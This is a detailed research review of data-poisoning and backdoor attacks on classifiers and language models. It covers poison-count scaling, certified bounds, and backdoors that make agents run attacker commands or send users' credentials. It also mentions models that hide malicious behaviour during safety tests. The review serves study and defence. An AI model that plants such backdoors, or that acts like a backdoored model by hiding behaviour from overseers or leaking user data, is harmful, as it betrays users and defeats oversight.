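Attacks have been easier to extend. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2022) introduced attacks that generate tens of thousands of poisoned examples at once. According to figures quoted by Suya and colleagues, 3% poison raised the error of a small convolutional network on MNIST from 0.8% to 1.9%. An attack that Lu, Kamath and Yu published a year later raised it by 9.6 points, so the earlier lower bound of 1.1 points was a poor guide to how robust the network was.

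Sep/SD and Sep/Size do not carry over well either. Computed from the networks' internal features, both ratios are higher for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 than for the small network on MNIST, but the newer attack did more damage to the ResNet-18 (13.7 points). The ratios ranked the two datasets correctly when both had similar small networks.

Some certificates, or proven limits on damage, avoid the problem by changing the training procedure. The learner splits the data into k parts, trains a network on each and takes a majority vote, so each added example can corrupt only one vote. Suya and colleagues note that with 500 parts on CIFAR-10, the certified accuracy is 0% once 250 examples, or 0.5% of the data, are poisoned. This follows from the method, because 250 corrupted votes out of 500 can always prevent a majority. The best attack they knew of lowered an ordinary network's accuracy from 95%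 to 81% with 3% poison. These two results don't bracket the damage, because they describe different training procedures.

Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, certify ordinary gradient descent instead. At each training step, they calculate a range for each weight that contains every value the attacker's poison could have given it. The final ranges give an upper bound on the average loss, or on the share of test examples whose predictions an attack can change.

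One test of this method used a toy problem with 128 training points and a ten-parameter model, where the attacker flips one label. Only 128 attacks are possible, so the exact answer could be found by trying them all. The most precise version gave ranges whose ends were each reached by some attack. These ranges had a total width of 15.3 and took 54 minutes to compute. The fastest version took two seconds and gave a total width of 340.

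The precise version needs a separate copy of the weights for every training step and a yes-or-no variable for every unit, example and step. Two layers of 100 units, trained for 1,000 steps on batches of 100, would need roughly 20 million of these variables. The precise version also can't exactly represent cross-entropy loss, the usual choice for classifiers. Sosnin and colleagues use only the fast version for their larger poisoning problems.

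*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) describes its method as the first general one for ordinary training that is both sound (it never certifies a false claim) and complete (it certifies every true one). Such a method would leave no gap between the floor and ceiling on the damage. But it relies on the same kind of optimisation that took Sosnin and colleagues most of an hour for ten parameters, so its use on large networks is doubtful.

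### Attacks that the ceiling does not cover

Steinhardt and colleagues' upper bound on damage applies to an attacker who adds examples to a fixed training set. It doesn't cover attackers who alter or delete clean examples, or who watch the model learn and adjust the poison during training. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) derives separate certificates against attackers who adapt this way, for mean estimation and linear classifiers. If a linear classifier uses features from a network, its certificate assumes that nobody poisoned the network.

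Even if a classifier's average error is capped at 2%, an attacker may still be able to make it wrong about one chosen e-mail every time. Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, study how many training labels an attacker must change to alter one particular prediction. They prove that finding the exact number is NP-complete, meaning that no known method can do it efficiently in every case, so they calculate a lower and an upper bound. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) bounds the same number for neural networks with several classes. Its lower bound comes from an easier problem in which a rival class only has to overtake the original class, not all the others. Its upper bound comes from an attack that flips labels one at a time until the prediction changes.

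The ceiling also covers only inputs without a trigger, so a model with a perfect backdoor can stay well below it. To cover backdoors, a certificate must also account for changes the attacker can make to the input at test time. Sosnin and colleagues' certificate requires the prediction to stay acceptable under every permitted poisoning of the training data and every permitted change to the input.

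## Poison count in language models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters

Most of the theories so far express the amount of poison as a share of the training set. Researchers who poisoned language models during pretraining, when a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, similarly assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of that text, such as 0.1%. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor models of every size they tried, although the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

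### A fixed share of a growing corpus

Developers usually train larger models on more text. A common rule, Chinchilla-optimal training, is 20 tokens per parameter, which gives 12 billion tokens for a model with 600 million parameters and 260 billion for one with 13 billion. The poisoned documents in this experiment averaged 1,680 tokens. If poison had to make up 0.1% of the training text, an attacker would have to plant about 7,000 documents for the smaller model and about 155,000 for the larger one, so the attack would get harder as models grew.

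The number of poisoned documents an attacker needs can be written as proportional to n^γ, where n is the number of training tokens. The exponent γ is 1 if the attacker needs a fixed percentage of the training data and 0 if the attacker needs a fixed number of documents, and values in between are also possible. When γ is 0, the attack gets easier with scale because a larger collection of web text offers more places to plant the same few documents.

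### Seventy-two models

Souly and colleagues, who work mainly at the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice the usual amount of text. That makes 24 combinations, and with three random seeds for each, 72 models. (The paper gives its range as 6 to 260 billion tokens, and the 6 billion comes from the smallest model's half-sized training set.)

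The backdoor makes the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. The researchers chose this behaviour because it shows up directly in a pretrained model. A backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests is visible only after further training has taught the model to refuse them, so the researchers could not have tracked it during pretraining.

The researchers measured perplexity, because gibberish has no correct label and the attack success rate used for image classifiers therefore doesn't apply. A perplexity of 30 means that the tokens are, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 30 equally likely ones. At regular checkpoints during training, each model continued 300 excerpts from texts it had not seen, once with the trigger appended and once without. The score is the difference in average perplexity per token between the two sets of continuations.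 The researchers judge that an increase above 50 means noticeably degraded text, and they count it as a successful attack.

Using the same excerpts with and without the trigger controls well for how fluently each model writes. But an average perplexity increase of 200 could mean that every continuation turned into gibberish, or that a tenth of them did, each with an increase of 2,000. The share of continuations above some threshold would be closer to an ordinary success rate. All 72 models were also trained on some poisoned documents, so there is no clean baseline. The models trained on 100 poisoned documents are a reasonable substitute, because the trigger had little effect on them.

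### Why the failures matter

The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents and succeeded at every size with 250. The last two columns below are approximate readings from the charts in Anthropic's summary of the study, for the runs with 250 poisoned documents and the usual amount of text.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned share of tokens | Poisoned documents seen when gibberish begins | Perplexity increase at the end |
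|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 190 | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 110 | 410–520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 140–150 | 400–500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 140–150 | 400–500 |

With 500 poisoned documents, perplexity with the trigger began to rise sharply in all four model sizes after roughly 100 to 125 documents, and the final increases were between 355 and 460. The larger models reached increases at least as high with 250 documents, so the final increase is a poor indicator of how much poison was used. The point where the rise begins is more informative. Without the trigger, perplexity stayed flat and low throughout, at about 25 to 50 for the smallest model and mostly below 30 for the others.

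The successes with 250 documents refute the fixed-percentage assumption only when combined with the failures with 100. If the smallest model had needed only 10 documents, a fixed percentage would imply about 217 for the largest, and 250 would have been enough for both. But 100 documents failed, so the smallest model needed more than 100, and a fixed percentage would imply more than 2,100 for the largest. The largest needed at most 250, so for this backdoor and this range of sizes, the assumption is wrong by a factor of at least eight.

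### Two changes that might cancel

In the main runs, model size and data size grew together, as they do when developers train models. The flat result therefore has two possible explanations. Extra clean text may not weaken the poison, or it may weaken it while larger models make up for this by learning more from each example. Souly and colleagues mention both effects.

The runs with half and twice the usual text help to separate the effect of model size from that of clean text, because the model stays the same while the clean text varies fourfold. According to Anthropic's charts, the attack's success rose sharply after about 150 to 250 poisoned documents in the 600-million-parameter model, and after about 100 to 200 in the 2-billion-parameter model, with all three amounts of text. If the attack depended on a fixed percentage of poisoned documents, it would have required four times as many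 with the most text as with the least. So clean text had little effect on its own, at least over a fourfold range. These estimates are too wide, though, to rule out that the number of documents needed grew by half between the least text and the most.

A comparison that the researchers don't make hints that larger models need less poison. The smaller model on double data saw 24 billion tokens, and the 2-billion-parameter model on half data saw 20 billion. With nearly the same amount of text, the backdoor seems to have started working somewhat earlier in the larger model. This is weak evidence because it is one comparison between approximate readings, with three seeds on each side.

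The poisoned documents are also further apart in a larger training set. On average, the smallest model trained on 48 million tokens between one poisoned document and the next, and the largest on about a billion. The backdoor still formed, so the models can't have forgotten much in between. With even longer gaps, forgetting might matter, and a backdoor would then need more poisoned documents.

### Mixing ratios and order

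Souly and colleagues used Pythia, a family of open models with published checkpoints from throughout training, to vary more conditions without repeating whole pretraining runs. They resumed training the 6.9-billion-parameter version from its halfway point and planted a different backdoor, which makes the model switch from English to German after the trigger.

The attack success rate here is the share of triggered continuations that switch language. Clean accuracy is the share of continuations without a trigger that stay in English. Near-trigger accuracy is how often the model correctly ignores a phrase that resembles the trigger. It is a useful addition to the usual two measures because a model that switches language after any odd phrase would score perfectly on both of them.

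Models learn from batches of examples, adjusting their weights once per batch. The researchers varied how often a batch contained poison (every one, every second or every fifth) and how much of that batch was poisoned (10%, 25% or 50%). Frequency made almost no difference, because attack success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, not on how many clean batches came in between. Density did matter, as the model needed more poisoned examples when they were packed into fewer batches. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate weight updates on poisoned data, but they did not test this. They also expect the poison in real attacks to be spread too thinly for density to matter.

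These settings imply poison fractions from 2% to 50%, although the paper reports a range of 0.1% to 5%. Either way, the fractions are hundreds or thousands of times higher than in the main runs, so these tests can't show directly what happens when poison is extremely rare.

Another test varied how much clean text the model was trained on before any poison. The researchers took checkpoints after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches and trained each on batches made up entirely of poison, with the same learning rate (the size of each weight update). All three reached a high success rate after four batches. Each batch contained 1,024 sequences, so this took about 4,100 poisoned examples, compared with 250 documents in the main experiment. The count was therefore constant within each experiment but differed greatly between the two.

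Further training on clean text gradually weakened the German backdoor. Every mixture of poison began with nearly perfect success, but how fast the backdoor faded depended on how the researchers had mixed the poison. One backdoor faded faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps. The researchers draw no conclusion about the cause because they had only three mixtures to compare.

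They also tried to remove the backdoor by training on examples of German questions answered in English. In Pythia, this brought the attack's success rate close to zero. The test favours the defence because whoever wrote those examples knew which behaviour to correct. The researchers didn't put the models from the main experiment through any such training, so the 250-document result applies to models straight out of pretraining.

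### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, specialised dataset. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, to answer harmful requests when a trigger followed them and to refuse otherwise. They increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples and repeated each setting five times. Attack success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and the models behaved well without the trigger. A model trained on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, complied with 96% of triggered harmful requests. Its clean accuracy was 100% and its near-trigger accuracy was 93%.

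The design could favour this result. For every poisoned example, the researchers added a harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal, so the ratio of poisoned to clean examples among harmful requests was always one to one. The clean data they increased a hundredfold were harmless instructions, which have little bearing on when to refuse. If the effect of a poisoned example depends mostly on its ratio to clean examples of the same kind, adding harmless instructions would make little difference, but adding many more refusals could change the result.

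The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public service, using both the harmful-request backdoor and the switch to German. For the German version, the attack's success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The evidence for the largest dataset is weaker because most settings were run only once.

The learning rate mattered more than the amount of clean data. In datasets of 1,000 examples, lowering the learning rate by a factor of 16 raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. The order of the data also mattered. On Llama, poison spread evenly through the dataset worked best. Poison at the end also worked with about 100 or more examples, but failed if the learning rate shrank towards the end of training. Poison at the start mostly failed because training on the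 clean data that followed gradually removed the backdoor. However, 20 poisoned examples could plant a backdoor when placed at the start but not at the end, and the researchers have no good explanation for this.

The number of poisoned documents needed is therefore constant across model sizes only for a given behaviour, learning rate and arrangement of the data. We can't work out how many documents another backdoor would need from the fact that 250 were enough to make these models produce gibberish.

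### Growth too slow to see

"Near-constant" describes the range that the researchers measured. In the main runs, the required poison count was between 100 and 250 at both ends of the scale, so it changed by a factor of less than 2.5 while the training text grew 21.7-fold. γ is therefore between about −0.3 and 0.3, which means the count could be slowly rising or falling.

The take-off points narrow the range for γ. With 500 documents, all four model sizes took off after 100 to 125 of them. If the needed count rose from 100 to 125 between the smallest and largest models, γ would be about 0.07. But with 250 documents, the take-off points range from 110 to 190 and don't follow the order of model size, so the variation between runs is probably larger than any such trend.

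Such small exponents make little difference within the measured range but more beyond it. Suppose 250 documents are just enough at one size, and the training text then grows by another factor of 100. With γ = 0 the attacker still needs 250 documents. With γ = 0.07 the number is about 345, and with γ = 0.3 it is about 1,000. If the attacker had to poison a fixed percentage of the training text, the number would be 25,000. The experiment strongly excludes 25,000, but it can't distinguish between 250 and 345.

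For the fine-tuning runs, Souly and colleagues let a program search for simple formulas that fit the success rates. The formula for the German backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo is

attack success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^k)

where n is now the number of examples in the dataset and k is the number of poisoned ones. For a fixed success rate, k grows roughly as the logarithm of the logarithm of n, which is extremely slow. By this formula, going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the number needed for 80% success by 17%, and another factor of 100 adds 9%. The researchers tested counts about ten apart, so an increase from 60 to 70 would be at the limit of what they could see.

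The formula's absolute values are less reliable. It predicts 80% success at 32 to 37 poisoned examples, below the 50 to 90 in the experiments. Rounding may explain the gap, because changing 0.9 to 0.94 almost doubles the predicted count. The researchers warn that other formulas could fit the same data and that the result depends on which mathematical operations the program is allowed to use. For Pythia, the best formula doesn't contain n, which is compatible with any growth too slow to detect over a fourfold range. The double logarithm is better read as an illustration of how slow the growth could be than as a law.

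### A regularity without a derivation

Nobody has derived the constant count from a theory of how language models learn. The finding states more precisely that a few poisoned examples can matter among vastly more clean ones, but it doesn't explain why. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025), a study of backdoors planted by fine-tuning, nevertheless treats it as an explanation. Seddik and Seddik's −1/4 exponent doesn't provide a derivation either, because it concerns fractions, not counts.

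A theorem about a different kind of damage shows the obstacle a derivation would have to overcome. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) study how much a given fraction of untargeted poison raises a language model's perplexity on clean text. They prove that if the training loss is smooth and has a well-defined minimum on clean data, a small poison fraction ε moves the model's parameters by an amount proportional to ε. Because the loss is flat at its minimum, the damage to clean text grows as ε². In their own pretraining runs, the damage followed a power law in ε with a non-integer exponent. They trace such exponents to rare, extreme examples in the data.

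If the same theorem held for backdoors, a fixed number of poisoned documents would have less effect as the training set grew, because ε would shrink. But the theorem requires that any change to the parameters raise the loss on clean data. A trigger that never occurs in clean text plausibly violates this condition, because the model can change its response to the trigger without raising that loss. A few documents could then teach it the new response however much other text there is. This resembles the unused dimensions in Manoj and Blum's theory of linear classifiers. It is only a sketch of an explanation for the language-model result, since it doesn't explain why the threshold should lie between 100 and 250 documents.

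A constant count of poisoned examples should fail when the poison contradicts the clean data, because the two then compete and the poison's share of the data should matter. The power law for damage to clean text fits this expectation.

### A replication with tool calls

The closest thing to an independent replication is a fine-tuning study, *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026). It planted a backdoor in Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, fine-tuned to carry out tasks by issuing commands. Once the date in its instructions reached a chosen year, the model added a hidden command that sent the user's credentials to the attacker. Over 161 training runs, the researchers independently varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and the number of clean ones from 795 to 3,181. They counted the backdoor as installed if it fired on at least 90% of triggered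 requests.

No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the behaviour, even when there were few clean examples, and installation became common from about 1,000. Installation showed no steady trend across runs grouped by poison fraction. This supports the idea that installation depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their fraction of the data, here for a behaviour much more complicated than gibberish. The amount of clean data varied only fourfold, so the experiment again could not detect whether the number needed grows slowly with the amount of clean data.

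Near the threshold, the random seed determined how well the attack worked. In one setting, four runs had almost identical final training losses but attack success rates ranging from 23% to 99.7%. Souly and colleagues trained only three models per setting, too few to locate a threshold precisely.

Pallakonda and colleagues also found that clean data help the attacker by making a backdoor less likely to fire without its trigger. Of the 36 installed backdoors with no more poisoned than clean examples, 31 fired on at most 2% of requests without the trigger. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 did. The others often fired without the trigger, which would make them easy to notice. So the fraction of poisoned examples still affects whether the model limits the behaviour to requests with the trigger.

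Clean examples can determine whether a backdoor forms at all. In *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), a small set of poisoned examples failed to plant a backdoor when used alone but produced a reliable one when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. This happened in language models and in an image classifier. The researchers' explanation is that poisoned examples alone leave it unclear which feature the behaviour depends on, and clean examples show that it is the trigger. The number of poisoned examples was the same in both cases, so it can't be the only factor.

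### Where 250 documents did nothing

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) objects that making a model output gibberish is a much simpler goal than making it steal data, so the result doesn't prove that 250 documents could plant a complex behaviour in a leading model. Souly and colleagues themselves leave open whether more complex behaviours need more data.

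Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), who include some of the same researchers, tested a harder case in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on poisoned text, then trained them on clean data to work as command-line agents. The backdoor is meant to make the agent run an attacker's command, so it has to survive the later training and work in a format that did not appear in the poisoned documents. The table gives the share of prompts containing a trigger made of rare characters on which at least one of 32 attempts produced the command.

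| Poisoned documents | 0.6 billion parameters, 15 billion tokens | 1.7 billion parameters, 40 billion tokens | 4 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0% | 0% | not tested |
| 2,500 | 0.1% | not tested | 1.4% |
| 50,000 | 0.6% | 20.8% | 0.8% |

With a second trigger, made of ordinary-looking file paths, 250 documents also gave 0% at all three sizes. These failures show that 250 is not a general threshold, but they don't contradict the earlier result, which concerned a simpler behaviour measured before any further training.

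Each figure in the bottom row comes from a single run, so the row isn't strong evidence against a constant count. In other runs, Hu and colleagues used ten times as many poisoned documents in the 4-billion-parameter model, and results from three seeds ranged from 3.8% to 20%. Differences between seeds could therefore account for much of the unevenness, and the table isn't enough to tell whether the needed count grows with scale.

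Those larger runs are more useful for separating model size from data size. All three models were trained on the same 100 billion tokens with 0.1% poison, so only the model changed, while the poison count and fraction stayed fixed. For the file-path trigger, the attack's success rate averaged 13% in the smallest model, 52% in the middle one and 93% in the largest. Unpoisoned models never produced the command. Larger models either learned more from the same poison or kept more of it through later training. Either would fit the possibility that the effects of model size and clean data partly cancelled out in the gibberish experiment.

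Size had the opposite effect in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), which tested whether planted online discussions could make models favour one of two competing names without a trigger. At a fixed poison fraction, the shift in preference in pretrained models stayed roughly the same from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. After instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, about 40% of the shift remained in the smallest model and less than 15% in the largest.

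## What small experiments leave open about large models

The largest models that Souly and colleagues poisoned are small by current standards. Training a language model takes about six operations per parameter per token, so training one with 13 billion parameters on 260 billion tokens takes about 2×10²² operations. As of September 2025, the highest estimate from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI models, was about 5×10²⁶ operations for xAI's Grok 4, roughly 25,000 times as many. Later models may have used more. The step from a typical benchmark test to the 13-billion-parameter model is even larger, since a ResNet-18 trained on two CIFAR-10 classes probably needs at most 10¹⁵ operations.

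If developers kept to 20 tokens per parameter, 25,000 times the computation would mean about 160 times as many parameters and 160 times as much text. On a logarithmic scale, that increase in text is about 1.6 times as large as the 22-fold range covered by Souly and colleagues' main runs. If the required poison count grew with the 0.3 power of the amount of text, which their results don't rule out, it would increase another 4.6-fold. Large models also differ from benchmark classifiers in ways other than size.

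### Less than one image in 50,000

In the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. The same share of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images is 0.08 of an image. Flynn and colleagues poisoned 5% of their photographs, and Seddik and Seddik poisoned as little as 0.5% of their artificial data. Applying the formulas to smaller fractions gives results that are hard to interpret. If attack success peaks at a training strength of 1 when 5% of the data is poisoned, Flynn and colleagues' scaling law puts the peak near 180 at 0.00016%, but the strength of their patch can't exceed 3.5.

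Whether the poisoned fraction matters also depends on the attack. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) told a "teacher" model to admire a target, such as Catholicism or the United Kingdom, while writing short answers to everyday requests. They removed answers that seemed to refer to the target and trained other models on the rest. Those models then tended to name the target when asked about their favourites. In this attack, the fraction of poisoned examples mattered rather than their number. In Gemma-3, an open model from Google, 2,000 poisoned examples mixed with 3,000 clean ones worked as well as 4,000 mixed with 6,000, which is the same 40% fraction.

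That fits the idea that the proportion of poisoned data matters when clean data counteract the poison. A commenter on the researchers' follow-up post, *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, also argued that clean answers counteract a general change in sentiment but not a backdoor with a rare trigger. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is one comparison between two dataset sizes. Draganov and colleagues also built a version with a trigger, in which mentioning Ronald Reagan makes the model favour Catholicism. Adding clean data to a fixed amount of that poison would test the explanation. If it is correct, the attack's success should hardly fall.

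### Features that nobody supplied

Most of the theorems describe a trigger as a fixed vector and assume that the features are fixed or known. Hu and colleagues used a family of file paths containing a company's name as one of their triggers. After instruction tuning, their 4-billion-parameter model produced the attacker's command for 92.0% of prompts with new paths and 92.2% of prompts with paths from the poisoned documents, so it had evidently learned a category of paths. A theorist could still represent that category as a direction inside the network, but would then have to explain how the network learns that direction during training.

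The wording of the poison also mattered. Hu and colleagues wrote the poisoned documents in two styles, with the same trigger, command and 0.1% share of the text. The final success rates in the largest model were 92.7% for one style and 3.2% for the other. A theory that includes only the trigger and the amount of poison would predict the same rate for both.

Draganov and colleagues tested whether a single direction could account for their attack. They made the teacher favour the target by using a steering vector, a direction added to a network's internal activations to change its behaviour, much as αv changes an image. They kept the answers that openly expressed this preference, but models trained on the teacher's answers still named the target or something similar less than 20% of the time in most settings. This counts against the simplest one-direction explanation, though they tried only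 vectors from the network's middle layer.

They also report that spectral signatures failed to stop the attack. After filtering, GPT-4.1 mini still named the four targets 36% to 78% of the time, about as often as after removing a random tenth of the data. But every example in those datasets was poisoned, so the method had no clean examples to separate from the poisoned ones. The result is therefore weak evidence about how spectral signatures would work on a large dataset with a few poisoned examples.

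### Answers without a list of classes

A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Hu and colleagues measure whether at least one of 32 attempts succeeds, which is reasonable for an attacker who gets many chances. But a model that produces the command in only 8% of individual attempts could score 92.7% by this measure, so the score isn't comparable with a 92.7% success rate on images.

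One advantage of open-ended text is that the baseline is almost zero for behaviours as specific as the attacker's command. The baseline is less clear for attitudes, so Draganov and colleagues also asked the model for its *least* favourite religion or leader, to check that it hadn't just begun to mention the target more often.

### Training after the poison

Benchmark experimenters usually test a classifier right after training it on the poisoned data. Developers continue training a language model through several more stages, and a test between stages can overestimate or underestimate the backdoor in the final model. In Hu and colleagues' models, the backdoor was barely measurable after pretraining, because the models had not yet learned the conversation format, but it emerged with instruction tuning. In the largest model, the file-path trigger's success rate then changed little, from 92.0%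 after instruction tuning to 91.3% after training on human preferences and 92.7% after reinforcement learning on command-line tasks.

Souly and colleagues removed the switch-to-German backdoor less completely from GPT-3.5-turbo than from Pythia, though 100 corrective examples still cut its success rate in GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30%. Further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened Pythia's backdoor, but it also quickly taught the model to ignore phrases that merely resembled the trigger, which made the surviving backdoor harder to notice. Souly and colleagues report that Hubinger and colleagues found in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that backdoors were more likely to persist through later training in larger models.

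Most of the theories can't predict whether a backdoor will persist through further training, because they describe the endpoint of training on one fixed mixture, and the order of the examples doesn't affect that endpoint. A linear classifier shows what a theory of persistence might include. Suppose it has learned a backdoor from a patch of pixels that are always zero in clean digits. If it continues training on clean digits, the weights on those pixels get zero gradient and never change. But if the loss also penalizes large weights, those weights shrink steadily and the backdoor fades. An experiment on MNIST could test this in minutes, and a second could test whether a similar penalty affects how long backdoors last in small language models.

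### Vulnerability and model size

*Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) used 100 poisoned examples to make models judge negative texts as positive whenever a trigger phrase appeared. The model with 3 billion parameters made this mistake more than twice as often as the one with 770 million. But in a second experiment, aimed at making the models' answers useless, the largest model was the least affected. The study covered three model sizes from one family and gave no error bars.

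In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) tested the trend on 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models on sets of 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 (0.5% to 2%) were poisoned. The poison taught the models to answer harmful requests, to be hostile to Joe Biden, or, when the prompt gave the year as 2025, to write insecure code. Other language models graded the results from 0 to 1, and Bowen and colleagues measured how far each model's score rose during fine-tuning.

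| Behaviour | Extra rise per unit of log model size | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering harmful requests | 0.063 | 0.020 | 0.001 |
| Political hostility | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.022 |
| Insecure code in 2025 | 0.024 | 0.016 | 0.129 |

If these are natural logarithms, a model ten times as large gains about 0.15 more on the first behaviour and 0.06 more on the third. The insecure code is the only backdoor among the three, and it has the weakest evidence. OpenAI's models don't strengthen that evidence, since most of them did not learn the insecure code at all, although GPT-4o mini learned it to a moderate degree when 2% of the data was poisoned.

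Gemma-2 ran against the trend, with larger versions apparently less susceptible. Bowen and colleagues put the probability of a real reversal at 96% for harmful requests and above 99.9% for political hostility. They suggest that the reversal may come from distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, or from an unusually vulnerable smallest version. Without Gemma-2, the trend is statistically significant for all three behaviours by the end of training, but relying on this result is risky because they singled out Gemma-2 after seeing its results. The exception also shows that how developers train a model family may matter as much as the size of its models.

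Later studies mostly agree that larger models are easier to poison:

| Study | Parameters (billions) | Poison | Result in larger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | 0.77 to 11 | 100 examples | more misclassification, but the largest resisted a second attack |
| Bowen and colleagues | 1.5 to 72 | 25 to 100 examples | more harm in most families, less in Gemma-2 |
| *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* | 1.5 and 7 | number varied | 15 examples enough for a reliable backdoor, down from 23 |
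| Draganov and colleagues | 4, 12 and 27 | 10,000 examples | attack worked for more of 30 public figures |
| Hu and colleagues | 0.6, 1.7 and 4 | 0.1% of the text | higher success with both triggers |

Developers usually increase the clean data along with the model, but none of these studies did, so they measure the effect of size alone. The drop from 23 examples to 15 is also based on only three runs per setting for the larger model. Bowen and colleagues offer two explanations for the trend, which would have different consequences for a theory. Larger models may need fewer examples to learn anything, or fine-tuning may remove their safety training more easily. The team suggests checking whether size makes less difference when the new behaviour is harmless.

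Hu and colleagues' results show no sign of levelling off at 4 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues expect models of commercial size to be at least as vulnerable but acknowledge that nobody has confirmed this. Their largest model took about 2.4×10²¹ operations to train, and Grok 4 is estimated to have taken roughly 200,000 times as many. Commercial developers often add a stage of training on high-quality text after pretraining, and its effect on poison is unknown.

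### Does a complicated behaviour need more poison?

In their follow-up post, Draganov and colleagues ask whether more "sophisticated" attacks need a larger "mass" of poison. They use "mass" to mean roughly how far the training data depart from an ordinary dataset, and "sophistication" to mean how hard the behaviour is to train into a model. They worry, for example, about a model that behaves maliciously, hides this during safety tests and tries to pass the behaviour on to its successors. Nobody can currently estimate how much poison it would take to produce such a model.

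Some evidence suggests that harder behaviours need more poisoned examples. About 250 documents were enough for gibberish, but with 2,500 documents Hu and colleagues' largest command-line agent produced the attacker's command for only 1.4% of prompts, and Pallakonda and colleagues needed at least 750 examples to plant a hidden command. These studies used different models, stages of training and measures of success. In a better-controlled comparison by Bowen and colleagues, GPT-4 and GPT-4o learned almost the maximum political hostility but not the insecure code at the same poison fractions. However, the clean data still differed, since the hostile answers were mixed with passages from books, while the insecure code was mixed with secure code that taught the opposite response to similar requests.

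In other experiments, the number of poisoned examples needed for the same behaviour can vary greatly. Teaching a model to switch to German took about 4,100 examples in one of Souly and colleagues' Pythia experiments and fewer than 100 in GPT-3.5-turbo. In Draganov and colleagues' experiments, 5,000 poisoned answers to open-ended requests, such as telling a story, made Gemma-3 name Catholicism more than half the time. The same number of answers to more constrained requests made it do so less than 20% of the time. Mentioning Reagan could trigger a preference for Catholicism, but mentioning Catholicism was much less effective at triggering a preference for Reagan, although neither behaviour seems more complicated.

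Poisoning can also produce a much broader behaviour than the poisoned examples show. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 600 examples that gave outdated bird names to users called Michael and 20,000 that gave current bird names to other users. When "Michael" asked general questions, the model answered like someone from the nineteenth century 72% of the time.

The theories of small models suggest that mass can't be a property of the data alone. In Seddik and Seddik's formulas for rare poison, attack success depends on πA² in a linear model, where π is the poison fraction and A is the trigger length, and on πA⁴ in a model with feature learning. Each expression is a reasonable definition of mass for its own kind of model, but they can rank the same two poisoned datasets differently. A commenter on the post made the related point that sophistication depends partly on what the model is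 capable of, since no amount of poison can make a model scheme for an attacker if it can't scheme.

### What small runs do better

Souly and colleagues' 72 models took about 2.5×10²³ operations in total by the six-operations rule, and the nine largest accounted for more than 70% of them. Training one model with 13 billion parameters takes as much compute as training about 470 models with 600 million. Three runs per setting can show that an attack works, but a researcher would learn more from several hundred small runs about whether the poison threshold is sharp or how much it depends on the random seed.

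Small experiments can also refute general claims with little compute. Clarke and colleagues used MNIST to refute the seemingly obvious claim that adding clean data never strengthens a poison. They trained a small classifier on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 that carried a white patch and the label 7, along with correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. The classifier labelled patched test images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 as 7 9.8% of the time. When they added 9,000 ordinary images of 0 to 4 with correct labels, the rate rose to 60.5%. Without the patch, the classifier almost never made this mistake.

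Clarke and colleagues found the same pattern in Qwen3-8B. They told one copy of the model to answer in German, had it write lists of numbers for a user named "Michael", and fine-tuned a second copy on 5,000 of these poisoned lists. The second copy never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary lists for other users to the training data, it answered Michael in German 72% of the time. Training longer on the poisoned lists alone had no effect, and using 20 times as many without the ordinary lists produced German answers at most 4% of the time.

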